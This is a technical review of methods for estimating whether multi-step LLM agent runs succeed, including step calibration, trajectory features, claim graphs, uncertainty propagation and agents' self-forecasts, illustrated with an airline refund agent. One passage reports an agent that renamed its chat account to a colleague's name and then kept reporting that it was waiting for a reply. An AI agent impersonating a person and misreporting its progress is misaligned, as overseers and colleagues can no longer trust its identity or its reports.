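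These conditional probabilities are hard to estimate because few runs reach the later steps without an error. If every q is 0.95 and the airline runs 1,000 tests, about 377 runs will reach step 20 without an error, and about 81 will reach step 50. The standard error of the estimate grows from 0.7 percentage points at step 1 to 2.4 at step 50. The airline also needs to know which steps were right, and someone usually has to check that by hand.

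The plain accuracy of a step, p, is easier to measure, but it becomes a worse substitute for q as the run goes on. Lin and colleagues derive the gap at step k:

q_k − p_k = ρ_k × √(p_k(1 − p_k)) × √((1 − R)/R)

R is the chance that all earlier steps succeeded, p is the overall chance that step k succeeds, and ρ_k is the correlation between those two events. With p = 0.95 and a weak correlation of 0.1, the chance that step k succeeds once all earlier steps have succeeded is higher than p by 0.005 when R is 0.95 and by 0.029 when R is 0.36.

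The effect was measured in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores with a planner that can count the steps remaining to the goal. A step was counted as correct if it did not increase that number. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, the product of the step accuracies was 49.0% after 20 steps, while 62.2% of runs had no wrong step by then. After 50 steps, the product was 13.9%, and 27.4% of runs still had no wrong step.

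### When the step confidences are too high

Multiplying an agent's stated confidences in each step often greatly overestimates its chance of completing the whole task, because small overestimates at each step compound. If an agent claims 0.98 confidence per step but succeeds at only 95% of steps, the multiplied confidence for a twenty-step task is 0.67, while the actual chance of success is 0.36 if the steps are independent.

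Lin and colleagues separated the effect of overconfidence from the effect of ignoring correlation between steps. They gave Qwen2.5-32B chains of four unrelated questions, all of which it had to get right. On chains of maths problems answered in one conversation, the model's stated confidences multiplied to 0.840 on average. Its true step accuracies multiplied to 0.372, and it got 42.0% of the chains fully right. Overconfidence therefore added 0.468 to the estimate, while ignoring correlation subtracted only 0.048. Correlation will probably matter more in real agent runs, because the questions in this test were unrelated.

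Averaging the steps' confidence scores, or taking the lowest, avoids the shrinking product but does not account for the number of steps. If every step scores 0.95, both methods give 0.95 for a run of 20 steps and for a run of 200. Oh and colleagues tested averages of token-based uncertainty and stated confidence on τ²-bench, with two models and two kinds of customer service. The AUROC for predicting success ranged from 0.47 to 0.69.

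### Retries and the meaning of a successful step

Both the coin proof and the exact product assume that one failed step ruins the task, but many agents can retry a failed step. If the refund agent detects every failure and gets one independent retry per step, its chance of success rises from 0.95 to 0.9975 at each step and from 0.36 to 0.95 over twenty steps. If it detects only half of its failures, its chance over twenty steps is 0.59.

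How often agents recover from a mistake depends heavily on whether their environment reveals it. Rahman and colleagues found that software engineering agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test or an error message exposed the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of those tasks. A refund agent is probably closer to the second group, since the cancellation tool accepts a wrong refund without returning an error.

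Wang and colleagues use a simple model to show how much recovery can matter. In the model, a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or lost. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of being lost. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive. They chose the 3%, 5%, and 25% rates for illustration.

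The result also depends on what counts as a successful step. Suppose the agent looks up the wrong reservation and the database returns it correctly. The lookup itself succeeded, but the refund would now go to the wrong trip. Under another definition, a step succeeds only if the task can still be completed afterwards. This definition rules out the second coin example, because a first step that makes the second one fail no longer counts as a success. But the agent would then need to know whether the task can still succeed, which is what the operator wanted to estimate.

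In ALFWorld, the correlation between a step being correct and the run being error-free up to that point depended heavily on how a correct step was defined. For Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation was 0.035 when a step only had to avoid moving away from the goal, 0.178 when it had to be an action the simulation allowed, and 0.395 when it had to move closer to the goal. A reported step accuracy or correlation therefore means little unless the report also defines a correct step.

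### How an early error hides in later confidence

When an agent rates its next action, it judges how well the action fits the record so far. If the record contains a mistake, the action can fit it perfectly and still be wrong. After picking the wrong reservation, the refund agent might read that reservation's fare rules correctly, apply the policy correctly and call the tool in the right format. Each of those steps deserves high confidence when judged separately.

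Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Waiting would have been a sensible step if the agent had asked the right person.

They also examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. The original error typically came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. Claude, a language model, labelled the runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Rahman and colleagues, who used human-checked labels, found that 84.1% of failed software and computer-use runs ended on a step that looked correct.

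The ALFWorld agents were confident even when they made their first error. Qwen3.5-9B gave that action an average confidence of 0.856, and Llama-3.1-8B gave it 0.844. In about 60% of these runs, the agent later got back to needing no more steps to finish the task than it had before the error. Only 10% of the Qwen runs and 8% of the Llama runs went on to succeed, because the agents had used too many of their 50 allowed steps.

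Lin and colleagues list five sources of uncertainty: errors carried forward in this way, ambiguity in the request, gaps in the model's knowledge, unreliable tools or surroundings, and other agents. These sources can overlap, but they call for different responses. If the refund agent misread a date ten steps ago, it should go back and replan. If the flight-status service returned old data, the agent should query it again or check another source. If a second agent approved the refund, the airline should ask whether both agents could have made the same mistake, which is likely if they run on the same model. Oh and colleagues add that there is no simple way to estimate the uncertainty in what customers say and tools return, since it doesn't come from the agent's model.

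### Checking confidence along the run

An operator can avoid combining the confidence in each step by asking the agent, at each step, how likely the whole task is to succeed. Lin and colleagues propose scoring these forecasts with the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). It pairs the forecast at each checkpoint with the final outcome of the run, pools all the pairs, and computes an ordinary ECE. This doesn't require labels for individual steps.

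Forecasts that are too low early in a run can cancel forecasts that are too high later, just as errors can cancel within a wide bin in an ordinary ECE. Lin and colleagues therefore also check each step separately. They take the average forecast at that step and subtract the success rate of the runs that reached it. The table shows these differences for Qwen2.5-32B answering 300 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires looking up several facts, with at most six steps per question.

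| Step | Runs that reached it | Average forecast | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.490 | 0.657 | −0.166 |
| 2 | 299 | 0.634 | 0.659 | −0.025 |
| 3 | 256 | 0.842 | 0.680 | +0.163 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.624 | 0.345 | +0.278 |
| 5 | 29 | 0.559 | 0.276 | +0.283 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.453 | 0.133 | +0.320 |

Over all 954 checkpoints, the average forecast is only about 0.01 above the average outcome. The TC-ECE of 0.125 shows that the forecasts are miscalibrated, but not that the miscalibration changes direction. Correcting all forecasts with one common rule reduced the TC-ECE to 0.028 but increased the gap at step 6 to 0.414.

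All four models were overconfident late in a task. On the same questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident by 0.245 early on and by 0.608 later, though the later figure is based on only 13 checkpoints. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence was 0.117 too low in the first ten steps and 0.420 too high in the last ten. Llama-3.1-8B's confidence was too high in both periods, by 0.301 and then by 0.832.

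Lin and colleagues also compared the forecasts with a baseline that uses only the step number and is fitted to the outcomes of other runs. The next table adds the product of the agent's step confidences.

| Model and task | Measure | Stated forecast | Product of step confidences | Step number only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | TC-ECE | 0.125 | 0.084 | 0.046 |
| | AUROC | 0.591 | 0.630 | 0.562 |
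| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | TC-ECE | 0.209 | 0.193 | 0.021 |
| | AUROC | 0.533 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | TC-ECE | 0.650 | 0.093 | 0.009 |
| | AUROC | 0.293 | 0.662 | 0.768 |

The step number predicts success well in ALFWorld because successful runs end early and failing ones continue to the limit. The easiest type of chore took 16.3 steps on average and succeeded 96.7% of the time, while the hardest took 46.1 steps and succeeded 13.5% of the time. The product of step confidences shrinks with every step, so much of its AUROC probably also comes from reflecting the step count. Llama's forecasts did worse than guessing because they rose as the runs went on, when most successful runs had already finished.

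On HotpotQA, the differences between Qwen's forecast and the baseline were too uncertain to show which was better. Gemini's forecasts ranked its runs better than the step number did, but their TC-ECE was more than 0.2 higher. The baseline gives every run at step 10 the same score, so it can't help an operator choose which of them to check.

The agents' confidence in individual steps erred in the opposite direction from their forecasts for the whole task. In the last ten steps in ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence in its next action was 0.311 too low by the most lenient definition of a correct step, while its forecast for the whole task was 0.420 too high.

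## Estimating success from the record of a whole run

An operator can also wait until a run is over and estimate its success from the full record. Two methods from 2026 do this. Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC) uses the probabilities of the tokens the agent wrote and learns from past runs with known outcomes. Confidence Reasoning Graphs (CRGs) use a language model to read the text of the run, list the claims that must be true if the task succeeded, and rate each one. CRGs need neither token probabilities nor past runs with known outcomes.

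### Turning token probabilities into 48 features

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), of the software company Salesforce, described HTC in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*. HTC summarizes each run in 48 numbers, called features, in four families.

| Family | Features | What they measure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | 19 | How confidence changes during the run | Change in average token confidence from the first step to the last |
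| Position | 14 | The first and last steps | Average token confidence in the last step |
| Stability | 10 | How uneven confidence is within steps | Standard deviation of token confidence divided by its mean |
| Structure | 5 | The length of the run and its steps | Average number of tokens per step |

These features keep information that an average loses. Suppose the refund agent's average token confidence is 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 over three steps in one run, and 0.60, 0.90 and 0.95 in another. Both runs average 0.82, but the change from first step to last is −0.35 in the first run and +0.35 in the second. The stability features do the same within a step. Four tokens with confidences of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.50 have the same mean as four tokens at 0.87, but their ratio of standard deviation to mean is 0.24 instead of 0. The higher ratio could expose one doubtful reservation number in an otherwise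 routine tool call.

A logistic regression then turns the features into a confidence, as in Mammen and colleagues' probes. With 48 weights and only a few hundred labelled runs, the model could easily fit noise, so Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for large weights. One version penalizes the squares of the weights and keeps all 48 features. The other penalizes their absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero. The second version did better on most measures.

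They tested HTC on eight benchmarks, mainly with OpenAI GPT-4.1 agents that could write code and search the web. The table gives the reduced version's results on runs outside its training data.

| Benchmark | Runs | Features kept, on average | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 500 | 14.4 | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.752 |
| HotpotQA (several linked facts) | 500 | 7.6 | 0.082 | 0.182 | 0.729 |
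| StrategyQA (implicit reasoning) | 500 | 15.2 | 0.055 | 0.136 | 0.665 |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 500 | 15.2 | 0.048 | 0.070 | 0.816 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 500 | 13.8 | 0.059 | 0.117 | 0.749 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 448 | 23.4 | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 500 | 8.2 | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.644 |
| GAIA (web and file tasks) | 165 | 4.8 | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.686 |

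The agents' stated confidence was worse in every comparison that Zhang and colleagues report in detail. It had an ECE of 0.121 and an AUROC of 0.655 on SimpleQA, and 0.454 and 0.593 on GPQA. But seven of the eight benchmarks consist of questions with a single answer. HTC's ECE was highest on GAIA, the benchmark closest to an agent's ordinary work. None of the benchmarks involves changing a customer's records.

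The most useful features varied with the task. The most important one usually described the first or last step, but no family of features was enough on its own. In a test that pooled 3,446 runs from seven benchmarks, all 48 features together had an AUROC of 0.843, and the five length features alone reached 0.783. Those figures probably overstate how well the features predict success. Easy and hard benchmarks produce runs of different lengths, so a model can score well on the pooled runs by identifying which benchmark a run came from. That would explain why the pooled AUROC is higher than the AUROC on any single benchmark.

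### Good calibration when success is rare

HTC's largest improvement was on Humanity's Last Exam, where the ECE fell from 0.656 for stated confidence to 0.031. The AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644.

Most of that improvement came from matching confidence to the agent's low success rate. HTC's Brier score of 0.090 suggests that the agent answered about 10% of the questions correctly. At that rate, giving every run a confidence of 0.10 would produce an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.090, the same as HTC's. The logistic regression's constant term alone can make this correction.

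Zhang and colleagues also compared HTC with temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the log-odds of every confidence by one fitted number. After temperature scaling, token probabilities still had an ECE of 0.436 on Humanity's Last Exam. Temperature scaling can lower an inflated confidence towards 0.5 but not past it, so it cannot turn 0.9 into 0.1. A fairer comparison would have used a correction that can also shift confidence up or down.

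HTC's corrected scores are still useful, because an operator who relied on them would send almost every answer to a person. An operator who trusted the stated confidence would have let the agent act on answers that were nearly all wrong. But HTC's scores hardly help to find the few successful runs. If the scores follow bell curves, an AUROC of 0.644 means that about 10 of the 50 most confident runs are right, compared with 5 in a random 50. With stated confidence, which has an AUROC of 0.614, about 9 would be right.

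Labelling errors also matter more when success is rare. Zhang and colleagues used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge which answers were correct, and it agreed with human experts 90% to 95% of the time. If 5% to 10% of labels are wrong on a benchmark with a 10% success rate, a large part of the recorded successes could be mistakes.

### Moving a trained calibrator to new tasks

Zhang and colleagues also applied calibrators to tasks they were not trained on. A calibrator trained on SimpleQA had an ECE of 0.070 on HotpotQA, slightly better than the 0.082 of one trained on HotpotQA. On GPQA, its ECE was 0.304, three times that of a calibrator trained on GPQA.

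A calibrator trained on MMLU-Pro ranked runs on Humanity's Last Exam as well as one trained directly on that benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.645, but its ECE was 0.504 instead of 0.031. Its estimates still reflected the high success rate of MMLU-Pro. An airline that moves its calibrator from refunds to a harder task, such as rebooking after a cancelled flight, could have the same problem. Labelling enough runs of the new task to estimate its success rate might fix much of it.

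A general calibrator trained on seven benchmarks had an ECE of 0.118 on GAIA, lower than the 0.142 of one trained on GAIA. Zhang and colleagues present this as a step towards a universal reliability layer. However, the general calibrator's Brier score was 0.245, only slightly better than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 always scores. Its AUROC was 0.647, lower than the GAIA-trained calibrator's 0.686.

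### Splitting success into claims

HTC requires token probabilities, which some models do not return. CRGs instead work with the text of a single run. King and colleagues took the idea for CRGs from assurance cases, the structured arguments safety engineers use to show that a system such as a railway signal is safe.

The operator first writes down what success means. For business workflows, King and colleagues required that the agent achieve the user's main objective, keep the system's records consistent and comply with its policies. A language model then starts from the claim that the agent succeeded and splits it into smaller claims that are each necessary and together sufficient for it to be true. The model also restates general claims in terms of the task, so that "the agent followed the policy" might become "the customer's reason is one the insurance covers". It keeps splitting claims,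 for at most five levels, until it can check each one separately.

The reader then searches the run for evidence and cites the steps that contain it. It marks each piece as supporting a claim, undermining it or leaving it unverified. A model uses this evidence and a shortened record of the run to estimate the probability that each claim is true, with a separate call for each claim. The confidence in the whole task is the product of these probabilities.

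For the refund agent, the first split might give two claims, "the customer got the cancellation and refund she asked for" and "the agent followed the policy". Splitting each claim in two gives four. The ratings here are invented.

| Claim | Evidence in the run | Mark | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cancelled the trip she meant | The cancellation call contains the reservation number she gave | Supports | 0.95 |
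| The refund will reach her card | The tool reported success, but the agent did not look at the reservation again | Unverified | 0.90 |
| She qualifies for a refund | The reservation includes insurance, and her doctor told her not to fly | Supports | 0.95 |
| She agreed before the agent cancelled | She answered yes to a description of the cancellation | Supports | 0.98 |

The four ratings multiply to 0.80, which is the confidence in the whole task. If the customer had said only that her plans had changed and the agent had cancelled anyway, the tool would still have reported success. But the reader could have compared her reason with the policy and rated the third claim at 0.05, lowering the overall confidence to 0.04. An employee who saw that number could trace it to the claim and the message behind it.

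The same structure can produce a wrong estimate that a person can correct. In one of the study's business tasks, the agent tried to open a support case with a status the system did not allow. After the system rejected it, the agent entered a valid status and completed the task. The reader cited the rejected attempt but missed the correction. It rated policy compliance at 0.10, and the successful run received a confidence of 0.08.

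### Why multiply the claims

Multiplying probabilities is easier to justify for claims than for steps. A run can succeed despite a wrong step, but if the reader has split the task properly, the run succeeds only when every claim is true. The claims describe the final result, so a mistake that the agent later fixed should not lower the estimate. The number of claims also depends on what the task requires, not on how many steps the agent took.

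As with steps, the product is too low when claims tend to fail together. The first and third claims probably do, because an agent that cancelled the wrong trip would also have checked the insurance on the wrong trip. Without any assumption about dependence, m claims with probabilities p₁ to p_m only set limits on the answer:

max(0, p₁ + … + p_m − (m − 1)) ≤ Pr(all true) ≤ min(p₁, …, p_m)

For the four refund claims, the limits are 0.78 and 0.90, and the product, 0.80, is near the lower one. The range usually widens with more claims, as it does with more steps.

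King and colleagues tried several rules for combining the same ratings on 192 business runs. The product had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the lower limit, 0.28 for the lowest single rating and 0.51 for the plain average. The average performs badly because one claim that is certain to fail barely changes it when there are many others. However, the lowest rating ranked the runs better than the product did, with an AUROC of 0.72 against 0.67.

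The product's good calibration may partly come from two errors that cancel. Language models tend to rate claims too high, and multiplying the confidences of dependent claims gives a result that is too low. How well the errors cancel depends on the reader, so an operator who changes the reader has to check the calibration again. On the main set of business runs, of which 39% succeeded, the open model Qwen-3.8 27B gave an average confidence of 0.39, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 0.15. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol split tasks better. Three models checked a sample of graphs for software tasks and found that its smaller claims fully covered the larger one in 92% to 99% of cases, compared with 67% to 82% for Qwen. They also found more overlap among GPT-5.6 Sol's claims, which would push its products down.

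### How well the claim ratings worked

The main test covered 900 runs on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software repairs; 975 on EnterpriseOps-Gym, a simulated workplace with business software; and 219 on SkillsBench, which has long tasks that need specialized instructions. King and colleagues left out the easiest software repairs and SkillsBench tasks. The agents ran on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3. On average, they succeeded in 73% of runs on SWE-Bench Verified, 39% on EnterpriseOps-Gym and 49% on SkillsBench.

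The table compares CRGs with plain stated confidence, where the reader gives one number after reading the whole run. In both cases the confidence comes from the reader, not the agent. King and colleagues computed the ECE with ten groups of equal size.

| Method and reader | SWE-Bench Verified: ECE, AUROC | EnterpriseOps-Gym: ECE, AUROC | SkillsBench: ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, Qwen-3.8 27B | 0.18, 0.66 | 0.49, 0.60 | 0.41, 0.65 |
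| Stated confidence, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.20, 0.57 | 0.58, 0.50 | 0.46, 0.54 |
| CRG, Qwen-3.8 27B | 0.09, 0.57 | 0.13, 0.62 | 0.11, 0.65 |
| CRG, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.16, 0.62 | 0.24, 0.67 | 0.22, 0.65 |

CRGs were better calibrated with both readers, but with Qwen they did not rank the runs much better, and they ranked software repairs worse. With other agent software, calibration also improved but ranking did not. On 304 runs of Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, the ECE fell from 0.19 to 0.11, while the AUROC fell from 0.64 to 0.54, close to guessing. On 305 runs of Codex, the ECE fell to 0.05 and the AUROC was 0.61, about the same as for stated confidence.

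The improvement in calibration came from rating the claims separately and multiplying the ratings. In an earlier test, the ECE was 0.38 when the reader was asked to think in terms of a graph and then give one number, 0.35 when it built the graph but rated only the top claim, and 0.10 with the full method.

Checking a run with Qwen cost $0.04 to $0.07. The runs themselves cost $1.06 on average for software repairs but only $0.15 for business tasks, so checking every run could add a quarter or more to the cost of a cheap workflow.

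### Scoring the decisions that follow from confidence

King and colleagues also used the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), which Sean Wu and colleagues introduced in 2026 to measure how good an operator's decisions would be if they followed the confidence signal. The operator accepts a result when its confidence is at least t. Accepting a correct result gains 1 point, accepting a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, and rejecting a result scores 0. With t = 0.9, for example, accepting a wrong refund loses nine times as many points as accepting a correct one gains.

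BAS averages the result over all values of t from 0 to 1. A run with confidence c is accepted only for values of t up to c, so its score is

- c, if the run succeeded
- c + ln(1 − c), if it failed.

A failed run scores −0.32 at confidence 0.6, −1.40 at 0.9, and −3.62 at 0.99. BAS therefore penalizes near-certain mistakes much more than ECE or the Brier score does. The 100 refunds from the start, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, have a BAS of 0.25. Correcting the confidences to 0.75 and 0.5 raises it to 0.30, and inflating them to 0.99 and 0.98 lowers it to −0.49.

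On the business runs, stated confidence had a BAS of −2.48 with GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.57 with Qwen. Both are worse than rejecting everything, which scores 0. CRGs with Qwen scored 0.37 on software repairs, 0.08 on business tasks and 0.14 on SkillsBench.

These scores look less impressive when compared with giving every run the average success rate of its benchmark, which would have scored about 0.38, 0.09 and 0.15. The Brier scores are similar too, at 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 for CRGs and 0.20, 0.24 and 0.25 for the constants. The operator has to know the success rate to use a constant, while CRGs came close to the same scores without any labelled runs, which is valuable for a new agent or a new kind of task. Once the airline has labelled a few hundred refunds, it should expect a confidence signal to perform better than this.

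BAS weights all values of t equally, but an airline that knows what a wrong refund costs needs the result at only one value. The score also depends on how close to 1 the confidence can get, because ln(1 − c) has no lower limit. King and colleagues say they capped confidence at 0.9999, which makes −8.21 the lowest possible score for a run. But they report averages of −13.7 and −13.9 for a method that asks the reader ten times whether the run succeeded, so those two figures must come from a different cap.

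### Combining token probabilities across steps

HTC learns how to weigh the steps of a run. An operator without labelled runs has to choose a rule, such as taking the average or the lowest value, and the choice can reverse the result, so that failed runs tend to score higher than successful ones. Bouchard and Chauhan combined three token-probability scores with four rules (first step, last step, average and minimum) across five models and four sets of tasks, which made 240 combinations. The AUROC was below 0.5 in 91 of them, and in 21 of those the gap was larger than chance could easily explain.

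On telecom support tasks with Qwen3.5-9B, the average over steps had an AUROC of 0.73, while the first step's value had an AUROC of 0.23. For GPT-4o mini, the lowest length-normalized probability in the run was one of the better signals on retail tasks, at 0.72, but one of the worst on telecom tasks, at 0.24. A longer run is more likely to contain a low value, so the minimum partly measures length. That would make it a better predictor where long runs usually fail and a worse one where success takes many steps. However, the samples are small, and only 12 of GPT-4o mini's telecom runs succeeded.

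P(True) was unreliable on the airline tasks, but on BFCL-v4, a benchmark of tool use over several turns, its AUROC was 0.75 to 0.85 for all five models. An agent's success rate does not show whether its self-assessment is reliable. Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 both succeeded on 74% of the airline tasks, but P(True) had an AUROC of 0.36 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.66 for MiniMax-M3. The calibration of self-assessments varied even more, with an ECE from 0.05 to 0.56.

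For Qwen3.5-9B on those airline tasks, comparing the outcomes of repeated runs gave an AUROC of 0.87. Repeating whole runs takes a lot of computation, so Bouchard and Chauhan also tried keeping the record fixed and resampling only the next action. With GPT-4o mini, this method's AUROC was at most 0.59. Much of the useful information seems to be in differences that develop later in a run.

### Following uncertainty through related steps

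Relational Uncertainty Propagation for Agents (RUPA) uses a fixed rule based on how the steps relate. *From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) represents the run as a graph. Its nodes are the agent's actions, the customer's messages and the tools' replies. Its links connect a step to earlier events that might affect it, for example because the step repeats an action, responds to an error or continues a line of reasoning. One of the seven kinds of link compares the step with the original goal.

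Each event has an uncertainty of its own. For the agent's steps it comes from the token probabilities, and for tool replies from signs of trouble such as errors or empty results. RUPA then adds a weighted average of the uncertainty in linked events:

G = Σ wᵢPᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Pᵢ is the uncertainty of an earlier event i. wᵢ depends on the kind of link and shrinks by a fifth with each further step back. The link's strength is 0.95 for a repeated action, 0.85 for a response to an error, and 0.35 when one event merely follows another.

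Suppose the refund agent writes a confident reply with an uncertainty of 0.1. The step before it also had an uncertainty of 0.1, but two steps back the flight-status tool returned an error, with an uncertainty of 0.8. The weights for these two earlier steps are 0.35 and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, so G = (0.35 × 0.1 + 0.68 × 0.8) / 1.03 = 0.56. RUPA multiplies G by 0.7 and adds the result to the reply's own uncertainty, giving 0.49. This example leaves out three parts of the full method: a running average of past uncertainty, the comparison with the goal and a learned weight for each kind of link.

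Ma and colleagues tested RUPA on τ²-bench, GAIA and Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. Its average AUROC across the three ranged from 0.577 to 0.861 for six open models, 0.01 to 0.05 higher than the best competing method for each model. On τ²-bench with GPT-OSS-120B, however, RUPA scored 0.577 and a competing method scored 0.716. The links seem to matter, since replacing them with random ones lowered RUPA's average AUROC with MiniMax-M2.7 from 0.718 to 0.681.

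RUPA's score can also guide the agent during a run. When Qwen3.5-27B sampled several actions at each step and took the one with the lowest score, it completed 21.3% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 10.5% when it picked one at random. But the score is a sum of uncertainties, not a probability, and Ma and colleagues report no calibration error for it. An airline would need labelled runs to estimate how likely a run with a score of 0.49 is to succeed.

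### Access, labels, cost and quality

The table compares the methods. The quality figures come from different agents and tasks, so small differences between rows mean little. For the two methods from Bouchard and Chauhan, the AUROC is an average that uses the best variant for each model and set of tasks.

| Method | Access needed | Labelled runs | Extra cost per run | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
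| HTC, reduced | Token probabilities | 165 to 500 per benchmark | Under 10 milliseconds of computing | 0.64 to 0.82 | 0.03 to 0.14 |
| CRG with Qwen | Text of the run | None | $0.04 to $0.07 | 0.54 to 0.65 | 0.05 to 0.13 |
| Agent's assessment of its own run | Text, or token probabilities for P(True) | None | One model call | 0.69 | 0.05 to 0.56 |
| Agreement between actions in repeated runs | Text and a copy of the systems | None | Three more runs | 0.71 | Not a probability |
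| RUPA | Token probabilities | None for ranking | Light computing and a small text-comparison model | 0.58 to 0.86 | Not a probability |

Labels are often the hardest of these to get. Lin and colleagues note that labels are often unavailable for whole runs, and an airline may learn that a refund was wrong only after an audit. With some labels, even a simple correction can help a lot. King and colleagues applied temperature scaling to Qwen's stated confidence, using labelled runs from a separate development set. On the business tasks, this lowered the ECE from 0.49 to 0.16, close to the 0.13 that CRGs achieved without labels. The same correction lowered the ECE of CRGs to 0.07.

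Nearly all the figures in the table are for finished runs, and by then the airline has already paid the refund. Zhang and colleagues suggest training HTC on partial runs to give early warnings, but did not test this. Ma and colleagues scored partial runs on GAIA and Terminal-Bench, and RUPA ranked them better than the competing methods did. The airline could pause the agent just before the cancellation call and score the record up to that point. It would have to measure the accuracy of that score separately, since the record would not yet contain the tool's reply or anything the customer said afterwards.

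## How accurately agents predict their own success

An operator can ask the agent's model to estimate the agent's chance of success before, during or after a task. A low estimate beforehand is a reason to give the task to a person, and a low estimate afterward is a reason to check the result. In published tests, however, these estimates are almost always too high.

### Forecasts at three stages of a software repair

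*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts of success made before, during and after the same tasks. The researchers randomly selected 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs that on average change 107 lines across about four files. The agents ran on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and a run could take about 15 minutes.

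A separate copy of the agent's model made the forecasts, so the forecaster had the same abilities as the agent but only the information the researchers gave it. Before the work began, it received the task and could read the code but not run or change it. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the agent's steps, it received the record of the work so far. Afterwards, it received the finished patch (the proposed change to the code) and could read the changed code. The table also includes a version of this final forecast in which the forecaster had to search for bugs first.

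| Model and success rate | Forecast | Average forecast | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before the work | 70% | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| | After the work | 73% | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| | After a search for bugs | 61% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before the work | 99% | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | After the work | 77% | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| | After a search for bugs | 62% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
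| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before the work | 64% | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| | After the work | 61% | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| | After a search for bugs | 47% | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

Every average forecast in the table is at least 20 percentage points too high. Using each model's success rate as the forecast for every task would have produced Brier scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20, which are better than the scores in all nine rows. An operator who accepted every patch with a forecast of at least 0.7 after an ordinary review would have accepted 72% of the failed patches.

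Forecasts made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than forecasts made after it, for all three models. This is odd, because the later forecaster had the patch as well as the task. But the differences are small compared with the uncertainty. For GPT, the 95% confidence intervals run from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. If the two forecasts were equally good, the earlier one would still do better for all three models about one time in eight.

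The agents' forecasts of success fell as they worked. Between the first and last checks, GPT's average went from 67% to 47%, Gemini's from 87% to 67%, and Claude's from 58% to 17%, which is below its true success rate. Confidence fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so a drop was not a reliable sign that an agent had noticed trouble. Claude's fell slightly more in successful runs, by 46 percentage points against 38. An operator who stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped successful runs as well as failing ones. Gemini may be an exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the work.

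### Asking the model to look for bugs

Asking a model whether a patch is correct, as in an ordinary review, encourages it to list the patch's good points. Kaddour and colleagues therefore tried telling the model to find problems instead. It had to explore the code, look for unhandled cases and other flaws, and report them before estimating the probability that the patch was correct.

In one task, the agent had to make the search function of Open Library, an online book catalogue, return an extra identifier for some books. Its one-line patch added the identifier to the list of fields the search fetches. The ordinary reviewer noted that this matched how the code handled other identifiers and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the data further and found that the function assembling the reply still left out the identifier. It gave the patch a 25% chance,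 and the patch failed.

The prompt lowered the ECE of all three models, and the share of failed patches that were given a forecast of at least 0.7 fell from 72% to 45%. The prompt also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52, because the model took almost twice as many steps.

The bug-hunting prompt seems to have lowered GPT's forecasts without making them much better at separating failed patches from successful ones. Forecasts fell by 0.12 on failed patches and by 0.11 on successful ones. An operator can get the same effect more easily with Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter curve to past forecasts and their outcomes. Platt scaling gave GPT's ordinary reviews an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting prompt.

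That 0.01 is less impressive than it looks. Kaddour and colleagues do not report testing the curve on held-out tasks. And because the AUROC is only 0.58, most of the improvement must come from matching the forecasts to GPT's low success rate, as it did for HTC on Humanity's Last Exam.

The other two models' forecasts may have improved in a way that a correction could not achieve, because they fell more on failed patches than on successful ones. Gemini's fell by 0.18 on failed patches and 0.05 on successful ones (p = 0.18 for the difference), and Claude's fell by 0.16 and 0.08 (p = 0.09). Neither difference is statistically significant, so a larger test could still show that the effect is the same as for GPT.

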